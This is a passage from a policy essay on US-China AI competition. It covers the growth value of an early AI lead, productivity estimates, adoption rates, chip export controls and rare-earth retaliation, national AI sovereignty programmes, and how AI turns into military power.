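Suppose two economies start at the same size, and AI lets one grow at 3 per cent a year while the other grows at 2. After 20 years the faster one is ahead by

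(1.03 / 1.02)²⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.22

or about 22 per cent. Now suppose that AI raises growth from 2 to 3 per cent in both countries, but one of them gets the increase two years earlier. Its lead is

(1.03 / 1.02)² − 1 ≈ 0.02

or about 2 per cent. If the extra growth lasts 20 years in each country and then runs out, the leader slows down first, the follower has two more good years, and they finish level. A three-month head start, about the current gap between the best American and Chinese open models, would be worth a quarter of one per cent.

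| What AI does to growth | Leader's advantage after 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it to 3% for 20 years, with the follower two years later | 2% | None |
| Raises it to 3% permanently, with the follower two years later | 2% | 2% |
| Raises it to 3% in the leader but only 2.5% in the follower, which uses AI half as widely | 10% | 21% |
| Raises it to 3% in the leader and not at all in the follower | 22% | 48% |
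| Raises it to 3%, after which the growth rate doubles every ten years, with the follower two years later | 18% | 97% |

The first four rows support Ding's argument. An early lead is worth little if the other side eventually catches up, and a lasting difference in how widely two countries use AI is worth several times as much. But even an early lead of 2 per cent adds up, over the whole period in the first row, to about 40 per cent of a year's output, which a government could spend on weapons or power plants before its rival caught up.

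The last row roughly illustrates what could happen if AI takes over research. Better AI would find new technologies faster, including better AI, so growth would speed up. A follower two years behind then misses out on two years of much faster growth. By the fortieth year the leader is growing at 45 per cent a year, and a two-year lead that was once worth 2 per cent of the follower's economy is worth almost all of it. No large country has ever grown that fast, but the example shows why people who expect automated research care so much about being first.

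In ChinAI, Ding concedes that such self-improvement could make AI spread faster than earlier technologies, but he doubts that it will remove the delay. He cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any of the code. They had to reorganise their work around designing tasks and feedback for AI agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the agents' bad code. He expects the same adjustments to take far longer across a whole economy. That is reasonable for hospitals and factories, but less persuasive for AI research, where a few companies do most of the work and can change quickly.

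In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models when leads fade and when they compound. The model has a leader and a follower, and the gaps between them in technology, deployment, hardware and sometimes capital affect one another. Better technology leads to wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the technology, and the income pays for more hardware. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the results fall into two groups. In one, imitation and slow investment erode the lead. In the other, the feedback is strong enough to turn even a modest lead into extreme dominance.

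In Sytsma's model, wide use of AI and reinvestment can produce a runaway lead even if AI doesn't improve itself, so the country that adopts AI fastest could gain that lead. The country behind can still delay or prevent this if it acts while the gap is small. However, the model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that companies can deploy it reliably, so its results apply more to a future economy than to that of 2026.

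It is also unclear who would benefit from AI self-improvement. Parker Whitfill questions the common assumption that it would entrench the American lead over China. If the follower can start the same process a few months later, or copy the results, the leader may not have time to pull further ahead.

### The productivity estimates

Forecasts of how much AI will raise American productivity over ten years range from less than 1 per cent in total to about 20 per cent. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, gave the best-known low figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work in the economy and that companies would find it worthwhile for just under a quarter of that, or 4.6 per cent of all work. With average savings of about 14 per cent on that work, productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.14, or roughly 0.7 per cent, over the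 decade. In 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast a gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035.

In 2023 Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years, raising productivity by 16 per cent in total. In November 2025 Anthropic's researchers estimated 1.8 points a year, or almost 20 per cent over a decade. They had Claude estimate how much time it saved people in 100,000 conversations, then assumed that the whole economy would adopt such tools within ten years. Their calculation leaves out the time people spend checking the answers, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude.

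Much of the difference comes from assumptions about adoption. If companies found AI worth using for all the work that Acemoglu thought it could affect, his method would give nearly 3 per cent instead of 0.7. All these estimates also predate the models of late 2026, which can do much more of a skilled person's work, so his figure for how much work AI can affect now looks too low.

In May 2026 JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* found that the gains needed to justify investment in AI had not yet appeared across the whole economy. In August McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

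Ding would expect this. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came in the following decade. The precedent is encouraging, but people can also say "it takes time" about a technology that will never pay off. AI can also raise growth for a while without making anyone more productive, because building a data centre adds to national output whether or not anyone makes good use of it. JPMorganChase estimates that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 and Chinese firms $98 billion.

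### Who is adopting faster

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. This is wide use for such a young technology, but the figures count a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

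Many American commentators think China is ahead. Klaassen and McDonald write in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) that China "may already be years ahead" in deployment. They point to 18 fully automated port terminals, 260 hospitals that use DeepSeek, and more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. They say the West lags far behind, with only 40 per cent of American and European firms using AI, but they give no comparable figure for Chinese firms.

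Some of their examples are also weaker than they look. One is an "Agent Hospital" at Tsinghua University, where they say virtual doctors treat thousands of patients a day with 93 per cent accuracy, but the project began as a simulation in which the patients were also AI programs.

The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, 54 per cent of the world total, against about 34,000 in the United States. China had around 2 million in operation and the United States just under 400,000. It is less clear whether Chinese factories are more automated, because estimates of China's manufacturing workforce differ. Klaassen and McDonald put the manufacturing workforce at 105 million in China and 13 million in the United States, which gives about 190 robots per 10,000 workers in China and 300 in the United States. The federation counts far fewer Chinese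 manufacturing workers, so by its count China has many more robots per worker than the United States. Many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and use no AI.

Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI. China has large cloud computing companies, but Chinese businesses use the cloud at half the American rate, and firms generally need it to run AI. The Wire China reports that China's top models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, even though more than 90 per cent of Chinese people are online. It adds that usage is hard to measure, because anyone can download an open model and run it without being counted.

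These observations are compatible because the two countries are spreading AI through different parts of their economies. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that China's focus on efficiency, adoption and physical machines results partly from constraints on its AI industry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how open models make AI cheap enough to use widely in factories, warehouses and robots. American companies, meanwhile, have mostly used AI for office work.

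How much AI adds to a country's growth depends partly on which kind of work makes up most of its economy. Health care is nearly a fifth of American output, so a tool that cut doctors' and insurers' costs by a tenth would be worth almost 2 per cent of the economy. China has much more to gain from better factories.

Public attitudes seem to favour China. In a 2025 survey that Klaassen and McDonald cite, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. Even so, Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year. JPMorganChase notes an obstacle in China, where two rulings have held that employers may not lay people off because of AI. This protects workers but reduces what a company saves by automating.

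### China's AI Plus programme

China's State Council published its targets for AI Plus in August 2025. It wants what it calls new-generation intelligent devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, in fields that include science, industry, consumption and government. It also wants a "fully intelligent" economy and society by 2035. No American plan has comparable targets for AI use.

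The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in China in June 2025, a little over a third of the population. China's industry ministry put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, above the 1 trillion yuan target that the country's 2017 AI plan set for 2030. The ministry's figure covers what AI companies sell, so it doesn't show how much more productive their customers have become.

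Victor Seow, a historian of technology, warns in his review of Ding that governments' reports of successful adoption depend on what they choose to count, and that systems which look coherent from a distance are often patchy up close. The 70 per cent target has this problem, because an agent that a ministry installs but nobody opens could still count towards it. China has already built more data centres than it uses. According to estimates that JPMorganChase cites, as many as 80 per cent may be idle because they lack advanced servers.

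The programme could still succeed. Chinese governments have used targets and subsidies to spread electric cars and solar power very quickly, though with a good deal of waste. AI may spread in the same way, but it is easier to check that a factory has bought a robot than that an office has changed how it works.

### Who uses the models, and who gets paid

American and Chinese models had about equal numbers of downloads worldwide in 2025, according to estimates in JPMorganChase's report. The comparison overstates China's position, because its labs release more of their models for download and the most popular American ones aren't available that way. RAND (2026) looked at visits to the models' websites from 135 countries between April 2024 and May 2025, and found that the Chinese share rose from about 3 per cent to 13 per cent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1. Website visits leave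 out people who use an app or run a downloaded model, so they probably understate Chinese use.

Revenue is far more lopsided. OpenAI said it was earning more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. MiniMax, one of the first Chinese model developers to sell shares to the public, reported $53 million for the first nine months of that year. Alibaba and ByteDance are much bigger than MiniMax, so the comparison exaggerates the national gap, but a large gap remains. Moonshot charges a quarter of Anthropic's price for its best model, so it would need four times as much use to earn the same. People who download the model's weights and run them on their own computers may pay Moonshot nothing.

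American firms received 75 per cent of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025 and Chinese firms 5 per cent, according to an OECD estimate in the same JPMorganChase report. Some Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed because they need the income, and Alibaba is aiming for $100 billion a year in AI revenue within five years. A lab that gives its models away can win users abroad, some of whom may come to depend on it, but it still needs funding for its next model.

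### Inventing first or adopting widely

Adopting AI widely does more for a country's growth than inventing it first, at least while followers can match new models within months. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so a 1 per cent rise in productivity is worth about $300 billion annually, 15 times OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Nvidia earns far more than OpenAI, but much of its revenue comes from other American companies, for which the chips are a cost.

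Inventing first is profitable. American labs can charge four times as much as Moonshot because many customers want the best model, and the labs' profits would shrink quickly if they fell behind. Inventing first also helps adoption somewhat, since a better model can do more jobs. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* warns that a simple contrast between American invention and Chinese adoption leaves out how well each country can absorb the technology and how deep its capital markets are. The United States may well do better at both invention and adoption in services, and China at adoption in manufacturing.

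Automated research is the main reason to doubt this answer. If it accelerates growth as in the last row of the table, a short head start could be worth more than decades of adoption. So far there is strong evidence that AI speeds up research, but none that it has accelerated the growth of a whole economy.

Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument concerns long-term growth and applies less to other ways AI could affect national security. Within those limits, it casts doubt on some of what Washington does to stay ahead. He considers shutting out Chinese students self-destructive, because they add to the large pool of AI engineers that he thinks gives the United States its best chance. Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, wants the country to build more power plants, revive its manufacturing and work out how to get companies and workers to use AI. Those measures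 would make Americans better off even if China did the same.

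## Supply chains, dependence and AI sovereignty

A country can also gain an advantage over a rival if it can refuse to sell something the rival needs and can't buy elsewhere. It doesn't need the best models or the fastest growth to do this. In the AI supply chain, the United States has this kind of power over advanced chips, and China has it over rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in, among other things, the strong magnets in motors and missiles.

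### How a network becomes a weapon

Political scientists call this weaponized interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a situation in which a state or other player can use its place in a network to gain bargaining power over the other members. The idea comes from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) starts from the shape of economic networks. A bank that needs to send payment messages joins the system most other banks already use, which makes that system more attractive to the next bank. Eventually most of the traffic runs through a few hubs, and leaving one is expensive unless everyone else leaves too. Companies build these hubs to save money, but most of the hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States.

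A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard can see every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To exploit other countries' dependence on a network, a government needs both legal authority and domestic institutions that let it give the orders. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. With its European allies, the United States could both read SWIFT's records and cut countries off from it. On the internet, it could make American companies hand over data, but it had no institutions for ordering them to exclude another country.

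Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two leading theorists of interdependence, had expected global networks to have several hubs and become less lopsided with time, so that states would depend on one another and hesitate to use that dependence as a weapon. In AI, the hubs are few and hard to replace, as Farrell and Newman predicted. But they belong to different countries, so a government that cuts off a rival may be cut off in return, which is closer to what Keohane and Nye expected.

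### Who can cut off whom

Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that leading a market isn't enough to control a chokepoint, and that a country needs something close to a monopoly. Nvidia passes his test with more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and so does China, which refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. Other stages of the AI supply chain vary a great deal in how concentrated they are and in how soon a cut-off would hurt:

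| Stage | Who controls it | How soon a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits with light | ASML (Netherlands) | Over years, since machines already delivered keep running |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), followed by Samsung and Intel | Within months, once stocks run out |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Within months |
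| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Over years, since chips already delivered keep working |
| Rare-earth refining | China | Within weeks or months |
| Electricity | Mostly each country itself | Rarely possible from abroad |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (United States) | At once |

No country controls the whole AI chip supply chain. The United States designs the best AI chips, but it relies on Taiwan to make most of them, on South Korea for most of the memory and on the Netherlands for the lithography machines used in chipmaking. ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, builds their light sources in California. This gives American officials a legal basis for restricting the machines' export, but the Dutch government decides on the export licences. It has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. If it did, Washington could still obstruct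 the sale, but that would cause a dispute with an ally.

Electricity limits how much AI a country can run, but it's hardly a chokepoint, because most countries generate their own. China generates more than twice as much as the United States, and no foreign government can cut off that supply.

Cloud services can be cut off fastest. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union put sanctions on it. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, by which time Nayara had gone to court. Control of the cloud can also give a government access to other countries' data, which is the panopticon effect. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that American authorities would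 never obtain French citizens' data without French consent, though he said it had not happened.

### Four years of chip controls

The controls of October 2022 stopped sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They also barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories, and they covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so TSMC couldn't produce equivalents for Chinese designers. One limit was on the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia made versions for China that calculated just as fast but had slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips.

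American officials closed that gap in October 2023 by limiting processing power itself, and they required licences for exports to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the processing power of its H100. In December 2024 Washington added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. The following month, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers with different access to chips.

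The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. It had blocked sales of the H20 to China in April, and it allowed them again in July. That summer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reassured critics that China wasn't getting even America's third-best chips. In December, the administration approved sales of the H200, America's second-best chip, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power.

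The United States tightened its export controls again on 16 November 2026 with a rule on remote access, the renting of chips in foreign data centres. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.

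The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit, little more than a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several linked sites. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes an exemption for systems that online retailers and social media companies use.

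The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because officials see a high risk that chips there will end up in China. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the transaction. The US government will therefore learn more about who has chips and who rents them, and will be able to block their access. It did not have this kind of power over the internet in 2019, but is now building it for computing by attaching conditions to the chips.

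The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, stressed that it had not written the rule and attributed it to the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The administration was divided over foreign chip sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month, according to CNN reporting relayed in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The week before the rule came out, Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia over a scandal involving an employee of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips. American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 as part of an inquiry into whether foreign firms were diverting chips to China.

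### China's answer in metals

China has usually responded by restricting mineral exports. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, one day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it required licences for exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. Within weeks Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant for lack of magnets.

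China took its largest step in October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. It placed export controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign products that contained Chinese ones. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States had long used the same method for chips. After Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, both governments suspended these measures for a year. This is good evidence that the two countries depend on each other, because the United States suspended a technology restriction it had only just introduced.

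A week before the remote-access rule, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). According to Global Rift, the licences for the first seven rare earths were never part of the truce and remain in force.

China objected strongly to the rule. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman accuses Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning applying American law in other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persists, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule still took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the dispute remained unresolved after the meeting,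 as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Within days China extended another suspension of export restrictions, covering critical minerals and other goods with military uses, to 27 January 2027. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) calls this temporary relief. Beijing didn't carry out its threat in November, but it kept the deadlines short enough that it can still do so soon.

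### Deny the chips or sell them

People who want to deny China chips generally share Anthropic's view that Chinese developers' biggest shortage is computing power. Those who want to sell chips to China argue that it is easier to influence if it depends on American chips than if it makes its own. Lutnick made this second argument in July 2025, when he said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

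In one respect the two policies depend on each other. A supplier has leverage only while the customer still needs its product and believes that it might stop selling. But if the supplier stops too often, the customer will start making the product itself. Washington had already reversed its policy on the H20 twice when Lutnick spoke, so a Chinese company planning its next data centre had good reason to expect another reversal.

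China's government has recognized the danger of depending on American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip had hidden features that would let someone track it or turn it off. Nvidia denied that it did. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to the *Financial Times*. Chinese customs officials turned away Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, but the government then reportedly let a few big companies order some.

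These refusals are strong evidence against the argument from addiction, because a government that turns down useful chips for fear of being cut off is unlikely to become dependent on them by accident. Beijing may also have wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei, or to bargain for a better chip than the H20. Either way, it accepted slower AI progress now in exchange for more independence later. The refusals do less to weaken the commercial case for selling, since Nvidia still earns money on any chips China lets in.

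Chinese companies are much keener on American chips than their government is. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its best guess. Analysts thought that Nvidia legally sold China about a million H20s that year. Each H20 has 15 per cent of the processing power of an H100, so together they equalled some 150,000 H100s. If both estimates are right, smugglers supplied nearly as much processing power as Nvidia's main legal product, though the H20 is better at running finished models than this comparison suggests.

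The smuggling estimate has a wide range because nobody counts smuggled chips. Court cases show that the trade exists but not how large it is. In December 2025, American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

Chinese output is almost as hard to estimate. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Neither number measures how much China can make alone, because TSMC had made more than two million of the main pieces of silicon in Huawei's chips, apparently for a customer that concealed where they were going. Huawei's leading chip uses two of them, so these were enough for about a million chips. Huawei had also stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory before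 the ban. The November 2026 rule makes another such order harder by narrowing the ways chip designers without American approval can have advanced chips made.

The evidence favours denying China American chips over selling them to keep it dependent, as a way for the United States to keep its lead, provided that Washington can enforce the denial. Chinese companies smuggle and rent American chips, which shows that they still want them badly, and their stockpiles will run out. Denial does encourage China to replace American suppliers, but Beijing had been funding that effort since 2014 and turned away chips even when it could buy them. The main drawbacks are that China can withhold metals and that Washington has to police other countries, which annoys them.

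### Exporting the American stack

The United States also wants other countries to depend on its technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, including chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and offered federal loans and guarantees to help foreign buyers pay. The order's stated aim was to reduce international dependence on AI from America's adversaries. A buyer with no AI industry would exchange one dependence for another, although an American package may well be better and come from a friendlier government.

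The programme conflicts with the chip controls. In announcing its November rule, BIS said the United States is "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology", but the rule makes buyers in Malaysia and Brazil ask for permission. Governments there that are choosing between suppliers can see that Washington may change the terms after they have built everything around American chips. The United States could sell more if it promised never to cut anyone off, but it would then lose the leverage that makes wide adoption strategically useful.

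China's open-weight models, often described as its answer to the American stack, create a much weaker kind of dependence. Once a company in Jakarta has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro and runs it on its own machines, Moonshot can't see what the company does with the model or turn it off. Beijing therefore gets neither what Farrell and Newman call a panopticon, the ability to watch users, nor what they call a chokepoint, the ability to cut them off. It does get both when customers use Moonshot's own online service, and anyone who has built products around Chinese models may want the next version. Anthropic has far more control because customers can use its best models only through online services. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world.

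China's open models give other countries a substitute for American AI, which weakens American leverage more than it strengthens China's. China does seek leverage through minerals and manufactured goods, because it can stop delivering them. In a 2020 speech, Xi Jinping called for making international supply chains more dependent on China so that it could retaliate against foreigners who cut off its supplies.

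### Countries that can't lead

Most governments have no prospect of matching American or Chinese AI. They worry more about losing access to it, and some hope to control a part of the supply chain that the two leaders can't do without.

AI sovereignty is the degree to which a state can build, run and govern the AI it depends on without another state's permission. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, describes sovereign AI as a nation's capacity to develop AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and companies. He takes this definition from a blog post by Nvidia, which profits from selling chips to governments that want to be independent. A country that follows this approach can have its own data centre, staff and language model and still rely on a single American supplier for the hardware.

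*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) tries to show how a country gains or loses this independence. It uses system dynamics, a method for tracing how causes feed back on one another over time. The model starts with a cabinet of AI servers, which needs chips, electricity and water. It then groups cabinets into data centres, whose combined capacity is the nation's total computing power. Training new AI models also takes data and skilled workers.

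In this model, growth in AI use creates shortages. For instance, it raises demand for electricity, and the shortage leads the government or companies to invest in power plants. If the new supply comes too late, demand falls and growth levels off. Each input has its own delay, so a country with plenty of chips can still stall because it has too few power lines or engineers. Buying or renting from abroad postpones the limit. When a government starts to fear a rival's AI power, it invests faster, and the rival does the same. Either may decide that damaging the other's inputs is cheaper than expanding its own.

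A country that keeps all its computing at home avoids foreign export rules but concentrates that computing in a few buildings that an enemy could attack. Clancy and Naugle point to Iran's deliberate drone attack on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, when debris also damaged a third data centre in Bahrain. Iran later threatened Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates, but didn't carry out the threat.

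Clancy and Naugle propose two measures of sovereignty, the domestic share of a country's computing power and the domestic share of its frontier models. The first share can rise when a country loses computing power. Suppose a country has 2 units of its own computing power and rents 8 from abroad. Its score is 2/10, or 0.2. If the foreign supplier leaves, the score rises to 2/2, or 1, although the country has lost four fifths of its capacity. Clancy and Naugle avoid part of this problem by measuring national power separately, but a government that aimed only for a high sovereignty score could easily make its country worse off.

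It's also unclear which computing power counts as a country's own. Clancy and Naugle compare AI to air forces and argue that a nation which buys fighter jets but can't design and build them will always rely on a foreign partner. By that standard, a French data centre full of Nvidia chips isn't sovereign, and neither is an American one whose chips came from Taiwan. Their model doesn't yet include a simulation or estimates. It assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power and leads to strategic competition, so it isn't evidence for either claim.

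### What three programmes buy

The European Union, India and Japan have chosen quite different parts of the supply chain:

| Programme | Aim | Planned cost | What it would still rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each | €20 billion, public and private | American chips |
| IndiaAI Mission | Cheap shared computing and models for Indian languages | 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.2 billion, over five years | American chips |
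| Rapidus, Japan | A Japanese factory for the most advanced chips from 2027 | About 2.9 trillion yen ($19 billion) of public support | Dutch machines and IBM's technology |

The European budget comes to €40,000 per chip if all five sites reach full size. One of Nvidia's best chips costs roughly that much, and the budget also has to cover buildings and power, so the EU will probably get fewer chips or need more money. The whole budget is about a twentieth of what American firms spent on AI in 2025. It might give European researchers and companies a fallback if American cloud providers withdrew, but it won't produce a European rival to OpenAI.

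India spends far less and aims lower. It rents chips to start-ups and universities at subsidised prices, and pays companies such as Sarvam to train models for Indian languages, which American firms have served poorly. This helps Indians even if no one cuts off India's access to foreign AI. But India still depends on foreign suppliers for frontier AI, and the Nayara case showed that the risk of being cut off doesn't come only from its enemies.

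Japan's plan is the riskiest of the three, because Rapidus had never made a chip commercially and has to compete with TSMC. But Japan already has a stronger position than its AI models alone would give it, because its companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chip factories need. Japanese politicians speak of "strategic indispensability", meaning that other countries should need Japan too much to mistreat it. ASML and SK Hynix give the Netherlands and South Korea the same protection, though neither country set out to win an AI race.

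The Gulf states offer cheap energy, land and capital instead. By hosting huge data centres with American chips, the Emirates hope to become too useful for Washington to neglect. Their position is weaker than Japan's, because other countries also have energy and land, and the Emirates need American permission to import the chips. Iran's attacks have weakened it further.

Other countries try to benefit from their position between the two powers. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states". They delay commitments, side with each power on only some issues, and help write rules that both might accept. Tran thinks they gain influence because nobody fully understands how advanced AI models work and the two powers can't check each other's models. A third country with trusted auditors could check the models for them.

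Singapore shows how fragile a broker's position between the United States and China is. It has good relations with both powers and a strong reputation for honest administration, yet it ended up on the American list of places where chips are likely to leak to China. Washington is suspicious of Singapore because of the same closeness to both sides that would make it a good broker.

### Is sovereignty the same as getting ahead?

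Wang argues that rivalry drives the pursuit of sovereign AI, and that governments invest more when their leaders perceive sharper competition. He finds this pattern in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. But he chose four countries that had all expanded the state's role in AI, so he can't show that governments that perceive less rivalry would have done less. He borrows a useful distinction from the political economists Linda Weiss and Elizabeth Thurbon, who separate states that want technological autonomy for commercial reasons from states that want technological superiority for military reasons.

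Several countries can have AI sovereignty at once, but a lead disappears as soon as a rival matches it. If France can run its hospitals on AI that no foreigner can turn off, it loses nothing when Brazil does the same. A state that cares only about its own gains (k = 0 in Grieco's formula) still has reason to want sovereignty, as insurance against being cut off.

AI sovereignty is a form of insurance, and it can cost too much. Suppose a cut-off from American AI and cloud services would cost the EU 2 per cent of a year's output and has a 1 in 50 chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is 0.04 per cent of output, or about €7 billion a year in an economy of €18 trillion. Spending that much each year would be reasonable if it removed the danger entirely. Five gigafactories would justify less spending, because they need American chips and so would remove only part of the danger.

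Being indispensable is closer to pursuing a lead, because photoresist protects Japan only as long as others can't make their own. Japan therefore has to worry about competitors, just as the United States does. Still, it needs to be ahead in only one or two such products rather than in everything.

The United States wants both superiority and sovereignty. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. India subsidises its own language models for much the same reasons. But Beijing will lose a means of pressure if the American mine and its magnet factories succeed, just as Washington will if Huawei does. A country that only wants to stop depending on others therefore threatens its current supplier, which may respond as though the country were competing for the lead.

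## Military and intelligence advantage

An AI model adds to military power only if a country's armed forces or intelligence agencies can get it, build it into something they use, learn to use it well and gain an advantage from using it. A country that leads at the start of this process can be behind by the end, as Germany was with radar in 1939.

### From a model to a political result

The process has five stages:

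model → fielded system → trained units and doctrine → effect in battle → political result

To use a model in the field, a military has to buy it and connect it to the data, networks and weapons that its units work with. Much of that material is secret, so the model has to run on classified computers. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) wrote that the United States had "little ability" to use the most powerful models for many of its most important defence needs. They blamed a lack of computing infrastructure and slow procurement. They wrote for Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory that may have an interest in this conclusion because it would do some of the extra work they recommend, but Kahl and Mitre made the same complaint.

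Units then have to train with the system and develop a doctrine, an agreed way of fighting with it. CSET's *National Power After AI* gives the example of Blitzkrieg, a new way of using motor vehicles and radios that other countries also had. France and its allies had more tanks than Germany in 1940. A modern example is Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that began in 2017 by picking out objects in drone footage. Emelia Probasco of CSET reported in 2024 that, with Maven, about 20 soldiers in one American corps could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps had been practising with it since 2020.

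Even a well-trained unit may gain little from AI in battle if the enemy adapts or if the unit lacks something else, such as ammunition. A corps that finds targets a hundred times faster is hardly better off if it has only ten shells a day. Requiring a person to approve each strike also limits how much time the software saves, and the United States and China both say that a person must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

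Success in battle doesn't guarantee a political result. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, which Ukraine's army used. But Ukraine switched to other systems, including Starlink, and Kyiv didn't fall.

Every step has to work, so the risks of failure compound. If each of the four steps has an independent 70 per cent chance of success, the chain succeeds only 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). A country that made one step certain to succeed would still fail about two times in three.

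### Why conversion could be fast

Anthropic expects governments to turn new models into military power quickly. It thinks that if a model reaches a new level in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drones, the government that controls the model can field it "in weeks, not years".

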